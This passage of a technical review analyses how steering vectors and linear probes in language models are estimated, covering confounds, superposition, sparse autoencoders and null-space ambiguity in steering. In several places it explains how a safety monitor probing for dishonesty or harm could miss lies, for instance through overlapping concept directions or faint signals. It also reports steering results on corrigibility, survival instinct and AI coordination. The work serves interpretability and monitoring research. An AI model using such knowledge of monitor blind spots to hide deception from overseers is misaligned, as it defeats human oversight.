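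Clean pairs average to the concept direction, which is the better vector for steering. Rajendran and colleagues also expect the average to be parallel to the reading vector for truth, but the concept direction and the reading vector need not match, as with cats and happiness.

### Bias and noise

Suppose the target concept has direction $v$ and confound $j$ has direction $u_j$. Let $p_j^+$ be the share of positive texts that contain the confound and $p_j^-$ the share of negative texts that do. Each difference is then

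$$\delta_i = v + b + \varepsilon_i, \qquad b = \sum_j (p_j^+ - p_j^-)\,u_j,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ collects everything that varies from pair to pair and averages to zero. If the pairs are independent and $\sigma^2$ is the mean squared length of $\varepsilon_i$, the average $\hat v$ of $n$ differences has the expected squared error

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert \hat v - v\rVert^2 = \lVert b\rVert^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

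The noise has a typical length of $\sigma/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as many pairs. The bias $b$ does not depend on $n$.

To put numbers on this, let deception and role-play have perpendicular directions of length 1. Role-play occurs in 80% of the deceptive texts and 20% of the honest ones, so the bias is 0.6 times the role-play direction. Let the noise in each pair have length 10. In a space of thousands of dimensions, random noise is almost perpendicular to any given direction, and the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true deception direction is about

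$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\lVert b\rVert^2+\sigma^2/n}}.$$

| Number of pairs | Role-play in 80% and 20% | Role-play balanced |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.85 | 0.995 |
| Unlimited | 0.86 | 1 |

With 100 pairs, balancing the role-play hardly matters, because noise causes most of the error. Noise and imbalance contribute equally at about 280 pairs, so a balanced set of that size is as good as an unlimited number of confounded pairs. A balanced set can still contain role-play, as long as both sides have the same share of it. Environment diversity and shift diversity instead require that the concepts don't always occur together in the data, and methods built on them can tolerate unequal shares that would bias a plain average.

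Repeating the estimate on fresh data with the same confound would not reveal the bias. Two researchers who each collected 10,000 confounded pairs would get vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.99 to each other but only 0.85 to the true direction. The confound also makes the estimate look more stable. With 100 pairs each, two confounded estimates have a similarity of 0.58, compared with 0.50 for two balanced ones, because the confounded estimates share a role-play component as well as a deception component.

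Variety matters for the noise because the formula assumes independent pairs, and pairs built from the same prompt share that prompt's quirks. Suppose half of $\sigma^2$ comes from the prompt, and 100 pairs come from only five prompts. That half then averages over five prompts instead of 100, so the squared noise is $50/5 + 50/100 = 10.5$ instead of 1. Even with role-play balanced, the cosine similarity drops from 0.71 to 0.29. Using a different prompt for each of the 100 pairs would restore it to 0.71.

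### Confounds in real activations

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a topic confound. For ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, they built two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and in the other about 90% of the examples came from a single group of topics. They computed each steering vector by subtracting the mean of all classes from the mean of the target class. With the skewed data, the vector's cosine similarity to the topic direction reached 0.849, so its similarity to any direction perpendicular to the topic direction could be at most 0.53. The steering score, which combines the concept's presence with fluency and relevance, fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306.

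Deleting the topic component raised the score to 0.583, so the concept was already in the vector. But this fix requires knowing what the confound is. The paper's own method needs no topic labels. It finds the directions along which the target class varies more than the other classes do, and keeps only the part of the steering vector that lies along them. On the skewed data it scored 0.543, 88% of its score on balanced data. The method would probably miss a confound that occurs only with the target. For example, if role-play appeared only in the deceptive texts, it would look like part of deception.

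Confounds also arise by accident, and some are hard to remove by balancing. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) studied a small Llama model that had to label statements as following from a premise ("entailment") or contradicting it. The model labelled almost everything as entailment. It could infer who was taller than whom, but it never labelled "Alice is married to Alice" as contradicting her being married to Bob. Yuan and Vlachos subtracted the model's mean activation on failures from its mean activation on successes and added the difference at a late layer.

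Accuracy rose to 100% on the kinds of problem the model had failed, but fell from 99.6% to 40.4% on the kinds it had already solved, because the model now reported contradictions that weren't there. The vector had mostly captured a preference for one label. One suggested remedy is to balance successes and failures within each label. That would be difficult for this model, since it had detected none of the 4,957 contradictions in the data and so had no successes of that kind to add.

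### Stable vectors and unreliable steering

Real contrast pairs may be less noisy than those in the worked example. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) computed mean differences for 36 multiple-choice datasets on the attitudes and behaviour of AI assistants, using 250 pairs per dataset and activations from layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-chat. They tested each vector on 500 new prompts, counting it as successful if it widened the gap in score between the answer that matched the behaviour and the other answer.

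The vectors worked on average, but they moved about a third of the test prompts the wrong way, from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst. Steering had larger effects and moved fewer prompts the wrong way where the individual difference vectors pointed in much the same direction as their mean.

In Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a vector from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 to the vector from all 500 for most datasets, and 150 pairs were enough for 0.95. The smaller samples came from the same 500 pairs, which raises these figures a little. Vectors for the more steerable behaviours converged with fewer pairs. For these behaviours, the differences within individual pairs were about twice as long as the mean difference, compared with more than four times as long for the least steerable. More noise in the less steerable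 behaviours would explain this, because noise lengthens each difference but cancels in the mean.

At a ratio of four, the noise in each pair is about 3.9 times as long as the mean difference, and averaging 250 pairs reduces it to about a quarter of the mean difference's length. The estimate is then within about 14 degrees of the direction that unlimited data of the same kind would give. A shortage of pairs therefore can't explain most of the failures. Either no single direction for these behaviours works for every prompt, or the average of the pairs converges on the wrong direction.

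The thesis favours the first explanation because changing the prompts didn't help. Braun and colleagues built vectors from the same questions in seven formats, which differed in whether the prompt included the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five examples. Vectors from different formats had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, although those from the same format had similarities above 0.99 once they were built from 200 to 500 pairs. More data would make each format's vector more precise without making vectors from different formats more similar, just as with the bias in the worked example.

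Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.07 are 86 degrees apart, so at least one of them must be 43 degrees or more from any single true direction. Some formats record activations at the token before the answer and others at the answer itself, and the model may represent the behaviour differently in the two places. This could explain some of the disagreement, but even formats that all record the answer had similarities as low as 0.25.

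The vectors from all seven formats nevertheless steered about equally well on average, perhaps because later layers barely respond to much of what differs between them. They also tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Their effects on individual prompts were much less similar, and those of some formats were negatively correlated.

Agreement among the difference vectors is a poor guide for choosing a format. For most datasets, the formats that used instructions without supplying the answer gave nearly the same vector from ten pairs as from the full set, yet they steered no more reliably than the others. A likely reason is that every positive prompt in a dataset began with one instruction and every negative prompt with another. Every pair then contains the same difference in instructions, which makes the vectors agree even if that difference has little to do with the behaviour.

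This also weakens the thesis's conclusion that better training data cannot fix unreliable steering. The seven formats changed the text around the same questions but did not balance confounds within those questions, which is the change that mattered in the experiment by Xenos and colleagues. The thesis describes its findings as correlations from one model and one kind of test.

### More examples and stronger steering

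Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, studied 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, from typing double spaces to deceiving the user or imitating Marie Curie. As they increased the steering strength, the target trait grew and then faded, while the text became steadily less coherent. The trait peaked at a low strength with few contrastive examples, but with more examples it kept growing at higher strengths, and text quality also collapsed at a higher strength. They plot this result only for a "vegan" persona, so it is unclear how much the gain varies between behaviours.

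The split into bias and noise suggests why more data would help. In the balanced version of the worked example, a steering vector of length 1 estimated from 100 pairs has a deception component of 0.71 and a noise component of 0.71. With 10,000 pairs, the noise component is only 0.10, so a researcher could steer about seven times as hard for the same amount of noise. With the role-play confound, the same increase in data reduces the unwanted component only from 0.76 to 0.52, so the researcher could steer less than 50% harder for the same unwanted effect.

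Bas and Novak also found that the size of the difference between positive and negative examples did not predict how well steering worked (a correlation of −0.045 across the 50 behaviours). Braun and colleagues had found that separation does predict success, but they measured it as the gap between the two groups divided by the spread within them. The raw difference does not account for spread, and noise can make it larger. In the balanced example, the mean difference has a length of about 1.41 with 100 pairs and 1.005 with 10,000. Bas and Novak likewise found that raw differences shrank as they added examples, while steering improved.

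Their standard dataset had 200 examples per behaviour, made by combining 20 questions with only ten distinct prompts, five for each side. If much of the noise comes from quirks of the prompts, adding prompts would probably help more than adding questions.

### Mean difference, principal component or classifier

The mean is not the only way to turn contrast pairs into a vector. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared it with the first principal component of the differences and with the weights of a linear classifier. They prove that the mean difference is the vector $v$ that minimises

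$$\mathbb E\,\lVert h_+ - h_- - v\rVert^2,$$

where $h_+$ and $h_-$ are the activations of the positive and negative text in a pair. Any average minimises squared error in this way, so the theorem gives no protection against confounds. In the worked example, the optimal vector is deception plus 0.6 of role-play. It is the best single step from honest texts to their deceptive partners, including the role-play that tends to come with them.

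They tested the methods on seven behaviours with a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions on which the steered model chose the intended answer. For open-ended questions, it gives the difference that steering towards the behaviour instead of away from it made to GPT-4's ratings of the answers, on a scale from 1 to 10. (One-boxing is a choice in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory.)

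| Behaviour | Mean, multiple choice | Principal component, multiple choice | Classifier, multiple choice | Mean, open-ended | Classifier, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 74 | 48 | 52 | 0.22 | −0.10 |
| Corrigibility | 90 | 68 | 82 | 2.28 | 7.58 |
| One-boxing | 64 | 48 | 50 | 2.66 | 0.09 |
| Refusal | 90 | 64 | 80 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Self-awareness | 80 | 32 | 36 | 0.76 | 0 |
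| Survival instinct | 64 | 58 | 44 | 0.89 | 1.46 |
| Wealth seeking | 62 | 56 | 54 | 0.44 | 2.52 |

The mean difference performed best in every multiple-choice comparison, though its length may explain part of its lead. Im and Li left it at its original length but scaled the principal component to length 1 and the classifier's weight vector to one standard deviation of the activations along it. They then tried strengths of up to three times those lengths. For corrigibility, the classifier's vector pointed in a similar direction to the mean difference but was much shorter. Length can't explain everything, however, because the classifier did far better on open-ended questions about corrigibility.

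A more basic flaw of the principal component is that it is the direction in which the differences vary most, whereas an ideal concept step is the same in every pair. In the worked example, role-play would add to this variance even after balancing, but deception would not. The principal component also picks up a confound that affects the mean. When Yuan and Vlachos tried one on their label problem, accuracy on the problems the model had already solved fell to 44.2%, nearly as far as with the mean.

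Rajendran and colleagues also found that the mean difference steered better than classifier weights in a small test of LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA. The model chose the right answer 25.7% of the time without steering, 27.0% with classifier weights and 28.8% with the mean difference. One might expect this if the classifier estimates a reading vector and the mean difference estimates a concept direction. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) still uses the mean difference because it is simpler and well supported. However, the filtered vectors of Xenos and colleagues beat the mean difference in all 12 combinations of model and task they tried.

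Steering with the mean can also make the intended answer less likely when the unsteered model already preferred it. On such questions, Im and Li found that this lowered the answer's average probability by 7 to 53 percentage points, depending on the behaviour, while steering with classifier weights raised it by 1 to 12 points. The mean minimises the error in moving negative texts to positive ones, but that objective does not cover texts that are already positive.

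One response is to let the vector depend on the text. Rajendran and colleagues weighted each contrast pair by how similar its question was to the one the model was answering. The weights would not change the direction if the differences unrelated to truth cancelled completely and the step towards truth were the same for every question. Weighting raised accuracy from 28.8% to 29.5%, but it also moved the model's outputs further from those of the unsteered model, with a KL divergence of 0.41 instead of 0.27.

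## Superposition: more concepts than dimensions

The worked examples so far involved two or three concepts at a time, but a language model probably represents many more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular, or even linearly independent. Researchers call this superposition. It limits what a probe can do even when the researcher knows every concept's direction exactly.

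### The toy network

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated superposition in a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input is a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, each of which stands for the strength of one concept. The network compresses the list to $d$ numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

The columns of $W$ are the concept directions, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each concept is absent with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Training minimises $\sum_i I_i(x_i-x'_i)^2$, where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error about concept $i$ counts.

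With five concepts, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network represented the two most important concepts as perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four concepts as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Without the ReLU, such a network never stores more concepts than it has dimensions.

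Opposite pairs work because the ReLU removes their interference. When only one concept is active, the raw reading for the other is negative, so the ReLU correctly outputs zero. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the simplest case, where two independent yes-or-no concepts share a single dimension as $h = f_1 - f_2$. The ReLU reading is wrong only when both are active. If each is active 5% of the time, it explains about 95% of each concept's variance, while the best linear reading explains 50%, however rare the concepts are.

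A concept's importance also affects whether the network stores it. With two concepts and one dimension, Elhage and colleagues varied sparsity and the importance of the second concept relative to the first. The network stored only the first concept, only the second, or both in opposite directions, with sharp transitions between these outcomes. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves bounds on the loss that corroborate some of these findings.

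Concepts can overlap because a network has had too little training, even when it has enough dimensions for all of them. In a replication with 20 concepts and 20 dimensions, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) at first found that about 82% of the concepts seemed to share dimensions at 99% sparsity. Each concept appeared in so few batches that the network needed more training. Deception may be rare enough in ordinary text for the same thing to happen in a language model.

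### How correlated concepts share space

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on concepts that always occur together but vary independently in strength. When the network had enough dimensions, it gave these concepts perpendicular directions. With fewer dimensions per concept, it placed them side by side, and with fewer still, it merged them. When it merges two concepts with input directions $a$ and $b$, the network keeps only the combination $(a+b)/\sqrt2$. Concepts that never occur together tended to get opposite directions.

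Merging concepts would be the worst outcome for a monitor. If a model stored only the sum of dishonesty and harm at some layer, a harmless lie and an honest but harmful answer could produce the same activation there. No probe, linear or not, could then tell them apart.

Real text has much richer correlations than these pairs. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network to record which of 10,000 common words occur in passages from Wikipedia. They found that overlap between directions can help as well as hurt. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so the network learned overlapping directions for them, and seeing "December" in a passage helped it reconstruct "Christmas". In 81% of the test passages containing "Beatles", the network reconstructed that word better from the whole passage than from the word alone.

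This kind of help is a risk for a safety monitor. If its measure of dishonesty depends partly on evidence of harm, the monitor could do well on typical text and miss harmless lies. A confounded probe fails for the same reason, but here the confound would be in the model's own representation. Prieto and colleagues found more of this sharing in networks with few dimensions or with weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights.

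Correlations in the data can also make the arrangement of directions more reproducible. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared the angles between 90 class directions in ten networks with 30 dimensions. Between networks trained from different random starting points, these angles had a correlation of only 0.17 when the inputs were uncorrelated, but 0.80 when correlations spanned all the inputs. So two models might have nearly the same angle between their directions for dishonesty and harm because their training data contained the same correlation.

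### A unique direction without an exact reading vector

Take three concepts in two dimensions, with unit directions $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ at 120 degrees to one another. If only one concept is ever active at a time, one text for each is enough to determine all three directions up to scale. An exact reading vector $w$ for concept 1 would need $w\cdot v_1=1$ and $w\cdot v_2=w\cdot v_3=0$. But the three directions add up to zero, so

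$$0 = w\cdot(v_1+v_2+v_3) = 1,$$

which is impossible. The direction is unique, yet no linear probe reads it exactly.

If only one concept is active, a ReLU removes the interference. Reading with $v_1$ gives 1 when concept 1 is active and $-0.5$ when either of the others is, and the ReLU sets the negative values to zero. If all three concepts are equally active, the activation is zero, so no readout can distinguish the text from one with none of them.

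A result in Shi and colleagues' survey implies that if $n$ uncorrelated concepts with equal variance share $d$ dimensions, linear readings explain on average at most $d/n$ of their variance. With 40,960 concepts in 4,096 dimensions, this limit is 10%.

### Noise from fifty other concepts

Linear probes can still work well under that limit. Suppose an activation is the sum of its active concepts' directions, $h=\sum_j z_j v_j$, where $z_j$ is the strength of concept $j$ and every direction has length 1. Reading concept $i$ along its own direction gives

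$$v_i\cdot h = z_i + \sum_{j\ne i} z_j\,(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

If the directions are random, each overlap $v_i\cdot v_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative and has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{4096}=1/64$, or about 0.016. If fifty other concepts are active at strength 1, their overlaps with the target partly cancel and add up to noise of about $\sqrt{50}/64\approx0.11$. A target concept of strength 1 is about nine times as large as this noise.

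This is consistent with the 10% limit because each concept is rare. If 50 of the 40,960 are active in a typical text, a given concept appears in about one text in 800, and its variance is a tenth of the noise variance. The probe explains little of the variance because small errors occur in every text, but it can still easily identify the texts that contain the concept.

Weak concepts are another matter. Treating the noise as a bell curve gives these AUROCs:

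| Strength of the target | 50 other active concepts | 200 other active concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

A faint trace of dishonesty in a long, busy text could therefore escape a probe that knows the right direction.

Random overlap may be a smaller problem than overlap between related concepts. If dishonesty and harm overlap by 0.3, harm alone adds 0.3 to the dishonesty reading, nearly three times the noise from fifty random concepts. This error also has the same sign every time, so averaging over many texts won't remove it.

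Even random overlaps can happen to share a sign, and fifty overlaps of 0.016 would then add up to about 0.8. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that linear reading needs a number of dimensions that grows roughly with $k^2$ to keep the error small for every possible combination of $k$ active concepts. Adding a threshold or an activation function to the probe makes little difference to this requirement. The best nonlinear methods need only about $k$ dimensions, apart from a logarithmic factor.

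The same paper shows that linear probes can read concepts accurately even when the concept directions overlap. It constructs cases in which all the concept directions are nearly parallel and each probe's reading vector is nearly perpendicular even to its own concept's direction. The probes still work because the vectors are long enough for the small remaining alignment to give a reading of about 1, while other concepts add almost nothing. But if the concept directions and reading vectors all have length close to 1, accurate reading requires the directions of different concepts to be nearly perpendicular.

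### When a sparse dictionary is unique

All these calculations assume that the directions are already known. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) points out that this is unrealistic for neural networks, where researchers must find the directions and the strengths together. Dictionary learning attempts this without labels by searching for a list of directions, the dictionary, such that each activation combines only a few of them.

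Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that two conditions make the answer unique up to order and scale when at most $k$ concepts are active at once:

1. No two different combinations of $k$ concepts produce the same activation. Equivalently, any $2k$ of the directions are linearly independent.
2. The data contain enough examples of every possible set of $k$ concepts. With randomly drawn strengths, $k+1$ examples of each set are enough.

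The second condition requires 135 examples for ten concepts taken two at a time, and about $10^{187}$ for 100,000 concepts taken fifty at a time. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so far fewer examples may be enough in practice. However, no corpus is nearly large enough for the theorem's guarantee to apply at the larger scale.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a stronger kind of uniqueness, again assuming that every combination occurs. No other dictionary of the same size describes the activations with as few directions, and any smaller dictionary needs at least twice as many for at least one text. They also require that no combination of up to $2k$ directions nearly cancels out, which keeps recovery stable when the fit is imperfect.

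A second theorem in that paper is closer to practice because it covers dictionaries too small to hold every concept. The data no longer need to contain every combination of concepts, but for every ordered pair, the first must sometimes occur without the second. This requirement is much like environment diversity and shift diversity. A good enough dictionary then recovers the most common concepts, but the guarantee covers a concept only if it is more frequent, by some constant factor, than all the concepts left out of the dictionary combined. It may therefore not cover rare concepts, and dishonesty may well be one of them in a general corpus.

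Dishonesty and harm may not meet these conditions. If they always occurred together, no method could separate them. If every dishonest text were harmful but some harmful texts were honest, sparsity could not determine the dishonesty direction, just as it could not determine the direction for false statements when every false statement came with role-play. Both learned directions would still be active on the right texts, but adding the dishonesty direction could also reduce harm by any amount.

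Suppose instead that one concept appears without the other in 1% of texts. The theorem's requirement holds, but in a sample of 10,000 texts only about 100 give direct evidence against representing both concepts with a single direction, and a training method can fit those texts poorly with little increase in its loss.

Correlation can also bring the two concepts' directions closer together. If the directions have an overlap of 0.9, raising one concept and lowering the other by the same amount moves the activation only 32% as far as it would if the directions were perpendicular. The texts that distinguish the concepts would then be rare and would produce only a small difference in the activations.

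### What sparse autoencoders recover

Sparse autoencoders are the usual tool for dictionary learning on language models. Each has a fixed number of latents, which pair a learned direction with a rule for when the latent is active. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) studies the best possible autoencoder of this kind for independent, equally sparse concepts. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, even this autoencoder recovers the true concepts only under strict sparsity conditions.

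If real activations met the conditions and training worked, repeated runs should find the same directions. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders with 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that just 30% of the latents were shared across seeds (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025).

Peng and colleagues report more stability in two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in an autoencoder with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger one, up to 131,072 latents. Autoencoders trained on different datasets shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

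The two results differ less than they seem to. The small autoencoder probably holds mostly common concepts, and the largest one has 32 candidate matches for each latent in the small one. Peng and colleagues also count two directions as a match at a cosine similarity of 0.7. A pair that barely qualifies is about 45 degrees apart, so about half the squared length of one direction is orthogonal to the other. This is a loose standard for a safety team checking whether a dishonesty direction also contains harm.

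Instability may matter less than one would expect from the 30% figure. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the stable latents carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text. The unstable ones respond mostly to rare surface patterns. But a stable latent can still be a mixture of concepts if every run mixes them in the same way.

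In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) produced such a mistake on purpose. They gave an autoencoder one latent and two perpendicular concepts, A and B, where B occurred in 20% of the texts with A and never without it. The latent learned A mixed with B at about a quarter of A's weight, instead of A alone, as it should have, because including a little of B reduces the average error. When B was less likely in texts with A than in texts without A, the latent mixed in a negative amount of B. A stronger sparsity penalty did not fix either case.

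Chanin and colleagues call this hedging and expect it whenever an autoencoder has too few latents for its correlated concepts. In Gemma-2-2B, hedging decreased as they added latents but was still present even with 65,536.

Adding latents worsens another problem, absorption, in which a latent for a general concept stops responding wherever a more specific latent takes over. For example, a latent for American cities might fail to respond to New York because New York has its own latent. Similarly, a latent for harm might fail to respond to harmful lies if another latent covered lies, and a monitor built on the harm latent would miss those texts.

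Peng and colleagues suggest that part of this problem comes from allowing too few active latents per text. As they enlarged their autoencoders, the best latent for words beginning with "a" first got worse and then recovered. This dip disappeared when the smaller autoencoders were allowed as many active latents per text as the largest.

When a researcher has labels for a concept, linear probes generally do better than sparse autoencoders. Chanin and colleagues cite *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) as finding that sparse autoencoders perform worse than simple probes on both familiar and unfamiliar data, even when the probes have very few training examples. Joshi and colleagues' labelled probe also beat GemmaScope on two safety-related behaviours, sycophancy and refusal, though such scores cannot show that a probe isolates its concept.

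### Concepts that need several dimensions

Dictionary learning looks for one direction per concept, but some concepts have no single direction. Suppose a model represents the seven days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle. The step from Monday to Tuesday points 154 degrees away from the step from Thursday to Friday. All seven one-day steps add up to zero, so a perfectly balanced set of contrast pairs for "one day later" would give a steering vector of zero. Moving every text forward by a day requires a rotation in the plane of the circle, which can't be done by adding the same vector to each text's activations.

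*Spectral Superposition* (2026) argues that such concepts may share a subspace because they are really related, and that treating each as an independent direction loses those relationships. Correlations in the data are one source of these shapes. In Prieto and colleagues' word network, the months form a circle because January occurs with February more often than with August.

The task can also produce such shapes without correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the compass direction from one American city to another. The network arranged the cities in a plane like a map, and a linear probe predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Averaging out all the dimensions outside that plane lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing only the plane lowered it to 22%.

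The data may determine such a plane but not any particular direction within it, just as a map can be described completely using either north and east or north-east and north-west. In simulations with concepts of this kind, Gerasimov and colleagues found that autoencoders recovered the right subspace on every run but divided it into different latents. Low agreement between runs can therefore mean that a researcher is looking for a single direction where the model has a subspace. The model may also represent deception as a subspace.

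### What more varied data can change

Texts in which dishonesty or harm occurs without the other make it easier to find each direction. They also let a researcher cancel the overlap between the two directions, using a reading vector that gives 1 for the dishonesty direction and 0 for the harm direction. If the two unit directions overlap by 0.3, that vector is about 5% longer than the dishonesty direction, so it picks up about 5% more noise from everything else. With an overlap of 0.9 and fifty other active concepts, the correction more than doubles the noise, from 0.11 to 0.25.

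This works for a few named concepts but not for all concepts. In 4,096 dimensions, a reading vector can be perpendicular to at most 4,095 independent directions. If there are 40,960 concepts, most of the overlap must remain no matter how good the data are.

New probe data leave the directions inside the model where they were. New training data for the model itself could move them, since the toy networks suggest that correlations in the training data influence which concepts overlap. Even then there is a floor. For $n$ unit directions in $d$ dimensions, Shi and colleagues give a classical bound under which the average squared overlap is at least

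$$\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}.$$

For 40,960 concepts in 4,096 dimensions, the typical overlap can't fall below 0.0148, and random directions already give 0.0156. More varied training text might shift overlap away from dishonesty and harm to pairs of concepts that rarely occur together, but it could not reduce the total much below what random directions give.

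## Steering: whether the direction that changes behaviour is unique

A direction can be useless for changing a concept even if it is perfect for reading it, and a direction that does change the concept may be one of many. An example adapted from Venkatesh and Kurapath illustrates both points. Suppose an activation has three entries and the later layers respond only to the first two. Making a text more formal moves the activation by $(1,0,1)$, and no other concept affects the third entry.

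The reading vector $(0,0,1)$ is then a perfect probe for formality, but adding it to an activation doesn't change the output. Adding $(1,0,0)$, $(1,0,1)$ (the concept direction) or $(1,0,-5)$ makes the output more formal, and all three have the same effect on it. A probe at the same layer would give them very different scores, though. After $(1,0,-5)$, it would indicate extremely informal text while the model wrote formal text. A team that steered a model towards honesty and monitored the same layer for lies could run into this problem.

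### The null-space argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that real models resemble the example on a much larger scale:

1. A small push changes the model's scores almost linearly. Let $J(x)$ be the Jacobian for text $x$, the matrix of rates at which each token's score changes with each entry of the activation. Adding $\alpha v$ then changes the scores by about $\alpha J(x)v$.
2. The Jacobian sends many directions to zero, or close to it. These directions form its null space.
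3. If $v_0$ lies in the null space, then $J(x)(v+v_0)=J(x)v$, so $v$ and $v+v_0$ have the same effect.
4. The null space is much the same for every text, so testing more prompts does not help.

One paper concludes that infinitely many vectors steer a model identically and that no amount of behavioural data can single one out. Its latest version reports a Jacobian of rank 57 at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, meaning that the model's output responds to 57 of 4,096 independent directions. For Qwen2.5-3B, the rank is 139 out of 2,048. On those figures, the null space, made up of directions that don't affect the output, accounts for 99% of the dimensions in Llama's activation space and 93% in Qwen's.

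The claim about rank needs evidence, although the algebra is correct. A Jacobian with a row for each of 128,256 tokens could easily have rank 4,096, which would leave no direction without an effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath therefore count only directions whose effect exceeds some small fraction of the largest, such as one in ten thousand, which makes the equivalence approximate. At the last layer, output diversity rules out a null space because no direction is orthogonal to every unembedding difference, so any ambiguity in a model with output diversity must come from the layers between the steered layer and the last one.

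*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence of low rank. It computed linear maps that reproduce a model's calculation for a given input, and found that their dimensionality fell steadily with depth.

The figures of 57 and 139 are weaker evidence because they come from the spread of activations over 200 prompts, not from the Jacobian. If each prompt supplied one activation, the estimate could not exceed 200, so at least 95% of Llama's activation space would have counted as null whatever the later layers did. The spread of activations is also the wrong quantity to measure. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, prove that a direction selected for its large average effect on the last layer can account for arbitrarily little of the variance in activations.

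The claim I find hardest to accept is that all texts share a null space. To be invisible everywhere, $v_0$ must lie in the null space of every text's Jacobian. According to the paper's appendix, varied prompts could in principle shrink this common part, but its illustration assumes Qwen's output is sensitive to the same 139 dimensions on every prompt. If each prompt instead added 139 new dimensions, 15 prompts would cover the whole space and the ambiguity would disappear.

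Real models presumably lie in between. Ostrow and colleagues computed Jacobians for text from Wikipedia, code, mathematics and news in four open models, and found that the average Jacobian can be quite different from the individual ones. The argument depends on how much the null spaces overlap, which they did not measure.

Finally, the equivalence holds only for small pushes. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that as $\alpha$ grows, the scores for any prompt approach those that the steering vector alone would produce after the model's final normalisation. These limiting scores can differ for $v$ and $v+v_0$, because normalising the two gives different vectors. If $v_0$ is perpendicular to $v$ and equally long, the component along $v$ after normalisation is only 71% as large as it would be without $v_0$, and the component along $v_0$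 is the same size.

### Experiments with random perturbations

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the prediction by adding random vectors perpendicular to $v$. An earlier version of the paper covered formality, politeness and humour, which they scored from 0 to 1 using word lists and stylistic features. For each trait, they generated ten answers to each of 100 prompts, with and without the added vector, and repeated this for ten random vectors.

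In the table, Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, and values below 0.2 count as negligible. The correlation is between the scores with and without the perturbation. The last column compares steering with only the random vector to steering with $v$.

| Model and trait | Cohen's $d$ | Correlation | Random vector alone, relative to $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
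| Qwen, formality | 0.075 | 0.285 | 100.4% |
| Qwen, politeness | 0.092 | 0.414 | 100.6% |
| Qwen, humour | 0.072 | 0.044 | 100.5% |
| Llama, formality | 0.096 | 0.192 | 96.8% |
| Llama, politeness | 0.085 | 0.347 | 100.4% |
| Llama, humour | 0.119 | 0.016 | 95.9% |

The last column counts against Venkatesh and Kurapath's explanation, although they treat it as support. A direction in the null space of the later layers should have no effect by itself, so the null-space argument implies a figure near 0%. The most likely reason for 100% is that $v$ hardly changed the scores either, in which case every vector would leave them near their unsteered level.

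Their test at different strengths fits this reading. They describe differences of up to 0.022 in formality as less than 2.5%, which implies scores of about 0.9 on a scale that stops at 1, leaving little room for steering to have a visible effect. They also expected a high correlation if the vectors were equivalent. No correlation exceeds 0.42, though randomness in the generated text would lower it.

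The latest version tests five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. It adds the rank estimates and a test on prompts with new topics and genres. The differences stay negligible, and Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that more varied prompts do not remove the ambiguity.

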